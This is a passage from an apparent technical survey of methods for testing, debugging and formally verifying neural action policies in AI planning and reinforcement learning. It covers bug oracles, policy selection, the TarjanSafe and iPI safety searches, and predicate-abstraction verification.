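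| Domain | Failed: earlier | Failed: comparison | Failed: combined | Solved: earlier | Solved: comparison | Solved: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 48.1 | 35.4 | 75.0 | 33.4 | 68.5 | 77.4 |
| Floortile | 2.6 | 9.3 | 9.6 | 31.6 | 23.3 | 32.4 |
| Miconic | – | – | – | 51.9 | 61.2 | 63.2 |
| Rovers | 99.4 | 44.1 | 99.2 | 37.5 | 29.3 | 37.7 |
| Sokoban | 73.2 | 6.1 | 73.2 | 28.5 | 5.3 | 28.5 |
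| Transport | 98.6 | 95.7 | 99.3 | 36.9 | 47.1 | 56.3 |

The largest gains were in Blocksworld, where dominance had helped little. Every Blocksworld state has a plan, so every failure there is a bug, but the combined oracle still missed a quarter of them. In Miconic, the policy never failed, so the tests concerned only the cost of its plans. The combined oracle did worse than one of its components only in Rovers, by 0.2 percentage points.

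In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, policy comparison alone found very little, probably because the saved policies were too similar. One policy solved 7 of the 43 tasks from the initial state, and ten together solved only 8. In Floortile, one policy solved 22 tasks and ten together solved 33. The method can expose a mistake only if another saved policy does better at that point, so it misses any weakness that all the saved policies share.

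The percentages cover only states that every oracle finished examining, so they do not reflect the extra time that running several slow networks takes.

Outside planning, He, Shi and colleagues (2026) also compare a policy with a related one in *Learning from the Test*. Their tool, Delta, first tests a policy for safety failures and records all its runs. It then trains a second policy, the challenger, on these records alone, and searches for starting states from which the challenger collects more reward than the original. Delta found an average of 2,518 such states per task across five simulated control tasks. When the same challenger was used to evaluate each tool, Delta's search found 50.2 per cent more of these states than the best of three existing fuzzers.

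Overall, the challengers were not much better than the original policies. In Acrobot, where the policy swings up a two-part pendulum, the challengers earned slightly less reward on average but still revealed 5,450 states where the original could have done better. This supports Sievers and colleagues' decision to keep competitors that perform poorly on average.

### Choosing among saved policies

Test results can also help a developer decide which saved policy to use. The usual ASNets procedure stops when a policy has solved all the training tasks for 20 rounds in a row, and keeps the last policy. But the training tasks are small, so a policy that solves all of them may still do badly on large ones.

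In 2025, Eisenhut and colleagues trained four networks from different random starting weights, for 240 rounds in total, and compared ways of choosing among the saved policies. Two methods used only the 20 training tasks. One kept the last policy, and the other kept the policy with the lowest training loss, which measures how far a policy's choices differ from those of the planner that supplies the training examples. Two other methods used 40 validation tasks, many of them too large for that planner. One of these counted how many validation tasks a policy solved.

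The other used a test score with three equally weighted parts: the number of validation tasks solved, the share of test states solved, and the share that a quick bound-maintenance oracle proved to be bugs. The test states were the same for all policies. They came from unbiased random walks, because a fuzzing bias would have produced different states for each policy.

The next table shows how many new tasks the chosen policies solved from the initial state, averaged over four repetitions. The last column shows the result when policies were chosen with knowledge of the new tasks, which is impossible in practice but indicates how much better the selection could have been.

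| Domain (number of tasks) | Last policy | Lowest training loss | Validation tasks solved | Test score | Chosen on the new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (60) | 39.3 | 42.3 | 50.3 | 50.3 | 52.5 |
| Childsnack (60) | 14.5 | 11.3 | 35.8 | 35.8 | 43.3 |
| Miconic (70) | 48.8 | 56.3 | 66.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| Spanner (84) | 6.0 | 6.0 | 81.8 | 73.0 | 82.3 |
| Transport (55) | 37.0 | 34.0 | 38.8 | 41.0 | 42.3 |
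| All ten domains (594) | 267.9 | 284.3 | 432.1 | 433.5 | 461.2 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the validation tasks. Counting how many of them were solved raised the total from 284.3 to 432.1, with about half of the increase in Spanner, and the test score added only 1.4. A developer who cares only about solving tasks from their initial states could therefore skip the testing.

The test score was more useful for the quality of the chosen policies elsewhere in the state space. On tasks that all the compared policies solved, choosing policies by test score instead of by counting validation tasks reduced the share of proven bugs from 66.7 to 47.5 per cent in Miconic and from 30.3 to 21.4 per cent in Transport. The share was lower in six of the ten domains, the same in two, and 0.1 percentage points higher in the other two. However, the score and the evaluation rely on the same kind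 of oracle, so neither would detect a weakness that such oracles tend to miss.

Eisenhut and colleagues also used the test score during training to decide which of the four networks to train further. With a budget of 40 rounds, this raised the number of solved tasks from 29.5 to 36.8 in Childsnack and from 16.3 to 20.5 in Floortile, but lowered it from 74.3 to 67.0 in Spanner. With 240 rounds, using the score rarely helped, although it raised the number in Childsnack from 35.8 to 47.0. Focusing on promising networks makes most sense when there is no time to train them all, and it risks neglecting one that would have improved later.

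In another variant, training could branch off from any earlier policy. With 240 rounds, choosing the branching points at random did about as well as ordinary training in most domains and clearly better in Childsnack and Spanner. The group suspects that random branching stabilizes the erratic training of ASNets. The group did not examine whether training on more tasks would have been a better use of the time spent on testing.

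### Training from bug states

A more direct way to use bugs is to train the policy on them. In *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs* (2025), Eniser, Lin and colleagues did this with reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns by trial and error from the rewards it collects. Their method starts some training runs in bug states instead of the usual initial states.

Before training, a fuzzer generates 500 or 1,000 pairs of states, each with one state that is harder than the other. After every 2 per cent of the training, the tester runs the current policy several times from both states in each pair. If the policy earns less reward from the easier state every time, that state counts as a bug and is added to a collection of possible starting states. A state is added again each time it fails a round of testing, so training is more likely to start from states that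 fail repeatedly. Because the comparison uses a limited number of random runs, it provides strong evidence of a bug but not proof.

A training run starts from a bug state with probability α(1 − Δ), where Δ is the average change in reward from one run to the next, as a fraction of the highest reward. Most of the experiments set α to 0.5, so an average change of 20 per cent gives a probability of 0.4. When rewards fluctuate more, more runs start from ordinary start states.

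Eniser and colleagues compared this with standard training in six simulated environments, five times each. They compared the number of bugs among policies with similar rewards, so that differences in overall quality would not distort the result. The method clearly reduced bugs at every level of reward in Lunar Lander and in Highway, a driving simulation. The results were mildly positive in two grid worlds, Go To Object and Dynamic Obstacle, and mixed in Intersection, another driving simulation, and Bipedal, the two-legged robot. The method produced high-reward policies somewhat less often than standard training did, though it always produced some of the best ones.

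The group offers two explanations for the weaker results. In a hard environment such as Bipedal, reinforcement learning is unstable, and a policy that practises on bug states may quickly forget how to act from ordinary ones. In an environment with few bugs, such as Go To Object, the policy may adapt too closely to those few, so the group lowered α to 0.35 there. Where results were positive, it is unclear how far the improvement extends to other states, because the group counted bugs in the same pool of states that supplied the extra starting states.

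He and colleagues trained the policy further on the challenger's runs from the states where the challenger had done better, so it could learn from a better solution instead of having to find one by trial and error. The average reward rose in all five tasks, by 12 per cent for a two-legged walker. A new search for safety failures, not limited to the states used in the extra training, found 105 in the improved walker, compared with about 252 in the original.

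## Testing for safety, locating faulty decisions, and formal verification

In *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning* (European Conference on Artificial Intelligence, 2025), Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues locate a policy's faulty decisions directly. When a policy is trained on bug states, those decisions have to be found through learning. The paper deals with safety instead of plan cost, and with tasks in which an action can have several outcomes.

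### From an unsafe run to the faulty decision

The tester specifies an unsafe condition, such as a car touching a wall, and any state that meets it is a failure state. The model lists the possible outcomes of each action without probabilities, so a policy is judged by its worst possible outcome. A policy is safe in a state if none of its runs from there can reach a failure state, and a state is safe if at least one policy is safe in it. A bug is a safe state in which the tested policy is not safe.

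Suppose a car turns a corner and, 27 steps later, accelerates towards a wall until it can no longer stop in time. Every state from the corner up to the last one in which the car could still stop is a bug. Later states are not bugs, because no policy could be sure of avoiding the crash from there. Jain and colleagues define a fault as a policy decision in a safe state that can lead to an unsafe state. Here the fault is the decision to keep accelerating in the last state in which the car could still stop.

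A run can contain several faults. In a state that is not safe, no policy can guarantee safety, but a lucky outcome may still bring the car back to a safe state, where the policy can make another faulty decision.

Testing begins with a fuzzer that searches for an unsafe run, a run of the policy that reaches a failure state. The fuzzer chooses only the initial state and the outcomes of actions. It leaves every action to the policy, unlike the random walks for classical planning, which choose their own actions. The fuzzer estimates how far each possible outcome is from failure and prefers the closest. If a truck must not reach position 100, a state with the truck at position 92 has a distance of 8. When several outcomes are equally close, the fuzzer can look further ahead along the policy's possible runs until one state is closest.

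A search then goes through the states of the unsafe run from last to first and decides which are safe. This is often much easier than deciding whether a plan is optimal. The policies learned both to reach the goal and to avoid failure, but the test ignores the goal, except that a run ends when it gets there. The search therefore only has to find a way to avoid failure, even if that means repeating the same states forever.

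### The TarjanSafe search

The most effective search in the 2025 paper is TarjanSafe. It takes its name from Robert Tarjan, whose 1972 algorithm finds sets of states that can all reach one another. For each state, TarjanSafe proceeds as follows:

1. If the state is a failure state, or the search has already recorded it as not safe, the answer is no. If it is a goal state or the search has recorded it as safe, the answer is yes.
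2. Otherwise, the search picks an action and examines every possible outcome in the same way.
3. If any outcome is not safe, the search drops the action and tries the next one. If no action remains, it records the state as not safe.
4. If every outcome passes, it accepts the action and returns to the previous state.

When an outcome leads back to a state still under examination, TarjanSafe provisionally treats that outcome as safe, because a run that stays in a cycle forever never reaches a failure. But suppose the search goes from s to t, and the only action in t leads back to s. Then t is safe only if s is safe, and the search has not finished with s. TarjanSafe therefore uses Tarjan's method to identify the state where it entered such a set of cycles, and records no state in the set as safe until it has finished with that entry state.

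A variant allows the alternative policy to depart from the tested one at most r times on any run. It counts the departures and skips any action that would exceed the limit. If one departure is enough to make a state safe, the policy needs only a small correction there, so r also roughly indicates how serious a bug is. Every bug this variant confirms is real, but it misses others. In particular, it cannot use a safe cycle that requires a departure on every round, however large r is.

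### What the safety tests found

Jain and colleagues tested neural policies in Blocksworld, sliding-tile puzzles and Beluga, and in four control problems such as balancing a pendulum. They also created a domain in which a truck moves along a line and must not drive past either end. Its accelerator and brakes can fail, and it may drop packages on the way. For the control problems and the truck, the group chose the best-performing unsafe policy. The results therefore indicate how well the method analyses failures, but are weak evidence of how common failures are.

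The fuzzer made 1,000 attempts on each benchmark instance in each of five configurations. Where actions had several outcomes, steering by distance found many more unsafe runs than choosing outcomes at random, except in Blocksworld, where no configuration found any. Unlimited lookahead worked best but took by far the longest.

TarjanSafe decided almost all test states in a fraction of a second. It often proved a state safe by quickly finding a cycle that avoided failure. LRTDP, an established algorithm for Markov decision processes, was slightly better at the hardest cases, where the task was to prove that a state is not safe. Value iteration, a standard method that first builds the whole state space, almost always ran out of memory.

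Limiting the departures to one or two did not confirm bugs any faster, and it confirmed far fewer of them. The limit sometimes sped up the search for faults, which also requires proving that an outcome is not safe. But with a limit of one, such a proof shows only that a single departure would not be enough.

Without a limit on departures, TarjanSafe found at least one fault in 86 per cent of the unsafe runs, and nearly always exactly one. A run that passes through a safe state and ends in failure must contain a fault, so in the other 14 per cent either no state was safe or the search did not finish.

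### Removing the exponential worst case

TarjanSafe's conservative handling of cycles can make it very slow, as Schmalz and Jain (2026) prove with an artificial task in *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*. The task has d layers and only 2d + 2 states, all safe, but there are 2^d paths through it, each returning to the first state. TarjanSafe cannot record any state as safe until it has finished with the first one, so it re-examines the same states along every path. With 30 layers, the task has 62 states but more than a billion paths.

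An obvious alternative is to mark the failure states and work backwards, marking each state where every action can lead to a marked state. The running time grows linearly with the number of transitions, but the program ran out of memory because the benchmarks have too many failure states to list.

Schmalz and Jain therefore developed iPI (Improved Policy Iteration). It builds a candidate policy from the initial state and visits each state at most once per pass. If every action in a state can lead to a state already marked unsafe, iPI marks that state too and tries other actions in the states before it. When iPI reaches a state it has already visited on the same pass, it provisionally treats that state as safe. Because this can be wrong, iPI makes further passes until one finds nothing unsafe or until it marks the initial state. Each unsuccessful pass marks at least one new state, so the number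 of passes cannot exceed the number of states, and the running time is polynomial in the size of the state space.

On larger versions of the 2025 benchmarks, iPI was about as fast as TarjanSafe and solved almost all problems within a second, including some with up to 80 integer variables. Another test used a new domain based on the game Flappy Bird, where a bird has to fly past obstacles and returns to the left edge whenever it reaches the right. TarjanSafe's running time on safe states in this domain grew exponentially faster than iPI's. The two had similar running times on unsafe states, because a search can often prove a state unsafe without following every path.

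### Proving that no unsafe run exists

The lack of unsafe runs in Blocksworld does not prove that those policies are safe, but formal verification can settle such questions. According to *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026), the most mature tools check single decisions, for example that a robot never moves forward when an obstacle is directly ahead. Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann (*Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, 2022) instead verify whole runs from a set of start states.

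Predicate abstraction takes a list of conditions, called predicates, and groups together states that satisfy the same ones. The verifier then works out which moves between groups the policy can make. If no sequence of these moves leads from a group containing a start state to a group containing a failure state, the policy is safe from every start state.

For example, a truck starts anywhere from 0 to 4 on a track with positions 0 to 10, where position 10 is a failure. The policy drives forward at positions 0 to 6 and backs up at 7 and 8. It would drive forward at 9, but it never gets there. The conditions "position at least 5" and "position equal to 10" produce the groups 0–4, 5–9 and 10. The policy can move from the first group to the second by driving from 4 to 5, and from the second to the third by driving from 9 to 10. These moves form an apparent path to failure, although no real run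 follows it. Adding the condition "position at least 9" separates 9 from 5–8. The policy never moves from 5–8 to 9, so the path disappears, which proves the policy safe from all five start positions.

Working out the moves takes the most computation. For each possible move, a solver must decide whether the first group contains a state in which the policy chooses the action and the action leads into the second group. The solver must account for the whole network, with a constraint for every neuron. Each neuron also doubles the number of cases, because its output is either its input or 0, whichever is larger.

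To save time, the verifier first allows fractional values for the task's whole-number variables so that it can use Marabou, a solver specialised in neural networks. If no solution exists even with fractional values allowed, no whole-number solution exists either. If Marabou returns a position of 2.5, the verifier can run it again, once with the position at most 2 and once with it at least 3.

In 2022, the group had to choose the conditions by hand. Mazouni and colleagues considered this a serious limitation, along with the need for a formal model of the task and full access to the network. Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann automated the choice in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (2023). Their tool looks for an apparent path to failure and tries to reproduce it with real states. If the rules of the task do not permit the sequence of actions, the tool adds conditions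 that exclude it.

If the rules permit the sequence but the policy would choose a different action in some state, the tool finds another state in the same group where the policy chooses the required action, and separates the two. In the truck example, the policy backs up at 7 but drives forward at 9, and the condition "position below 9" separates them. The number of states is finite, so with enough time and memory the process always ends with a proof of safety or a real unsafe run.

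### Network sizes and running times

The 2023 experiments covered 27 policies, each a network with two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons. Within 12 hours per policy, the tool proved 14 safe and 6 unsafe, and left 7 undecided. The table gives its running times for the Blocksworld policies that ignore the cost of moves.

| Number of blocks | 16 neurons per layer | 32 neurons per layer | 64 neurons per layer |
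|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 seconds | 13 seconds | 1 minute 22 seconds |
| 6 | 4 minutes 15 seconds | 4 minutes 41 seconds | 1 hour 39 minutes |
| 8 | 8 hours 6 minutes | undecided | undecided |

The nine policies for which the table gives either a time or no answer are all small by current standards, yet adding two blocks can multiply the running time by a hundred. General-purpose methods did worse. The group translated the policies into the input language of nuXmv, an established verification tool, and none of the methods it tried there proved any policy safe. But on three of the six unsafe policies, at least one of these methods found an unsafe run faster.

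Verification time depends heavily on the type of learned model. *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Jain, Cascioli and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to tree ensembles, which choose an action by adding up the outputs of many decision trees. The ensembles, trained to imitate neural policies, were typically orders of magnitude faster to verify than the networks and could match their quality on the benchmarks tested. A developer who needs a safety proof may therefore do better to replace the network with a tree ensemble than to wait for a faster verifier.

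The group's newest verification method, presented by Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2026) in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, calculates upper and lower bounds on the probability that a policy reaches a failure state from the worst start state. The networks again had two hidden layers of 16 to 64 neurons. The tool brought the bounds within 0.05 of each other for 16 of 32 policies, with a limit of 12 hours and 4 gigabytes of memory. For one four-block policy with 64 neurons per layer, the tool took about two hours to establish that the probability lies between 0.17 and 0.19.

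Policies that choose only among applicable actions were harder, and 9 of the 13 did not finish. This matters because the ASNets policies in the group's other tests also choose this way.

### Testing and verification compared

Suppose a developer requires that a truck never drive past the end of its line. A verifier can prove this for every start state and every combination of outcomes, which no number of test runs can do. But if the proof fails because a run is unsafe, the verifier does not check whether another policy could have avoided the danger.

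In 10 of the 16 cases that the 2026 tool completed, the policy fails with a probability of at least 0.95 from the worst start state. These probability bounds also do not show how much better another policy could have done.

When a policy runs into danger, safety testing checks whether the danger was avoidable and identifies the faulty decision. It only has to run the network, so a larger network slows each step but doesn't make the analysis harder. The 2025 experiments used networks with hidden layers of up to 256 neurons. Testing still needs a formal model of the task to search for a safe alternative.

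Steinmetz and colleagues hoped in 2022 that extensive testing could help to certify policies. Their method cannot certify that a policy has no bugs, since a pool of 200 states covers only a tiny fraction of a large state space. Random testing can support a weaker, statistical certificate. If 1,000 independent runs all stay safe, with start states and outcomes as likely as in real use, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 0.3 per cent of runs fail. That may be enough for a warehouse robot but not for a car. Biased fuzzing deliberately chooses unusual cases to find more bugs, so this calculation does not apply to it and a clean result is harder to interpret.

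A developer could test a policy first, since testing takes less computation, and then try to verify it if the tests find nothing. If the verifier finds an unsafe run, the developer can use TarjanSafe or iPI to learn whether the danger was avoidable and which decision was at fault. Vinzent lists four areas for the group's 2026 seminar, which Hoffmann co-supervised: verification of single decisions, verification of whole runs, testing, and repair. *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning* (Cascioli, Jain and colleagues, 2025), one of the repair topics, goes on from detecting faults in tree ensembles to fixing them.
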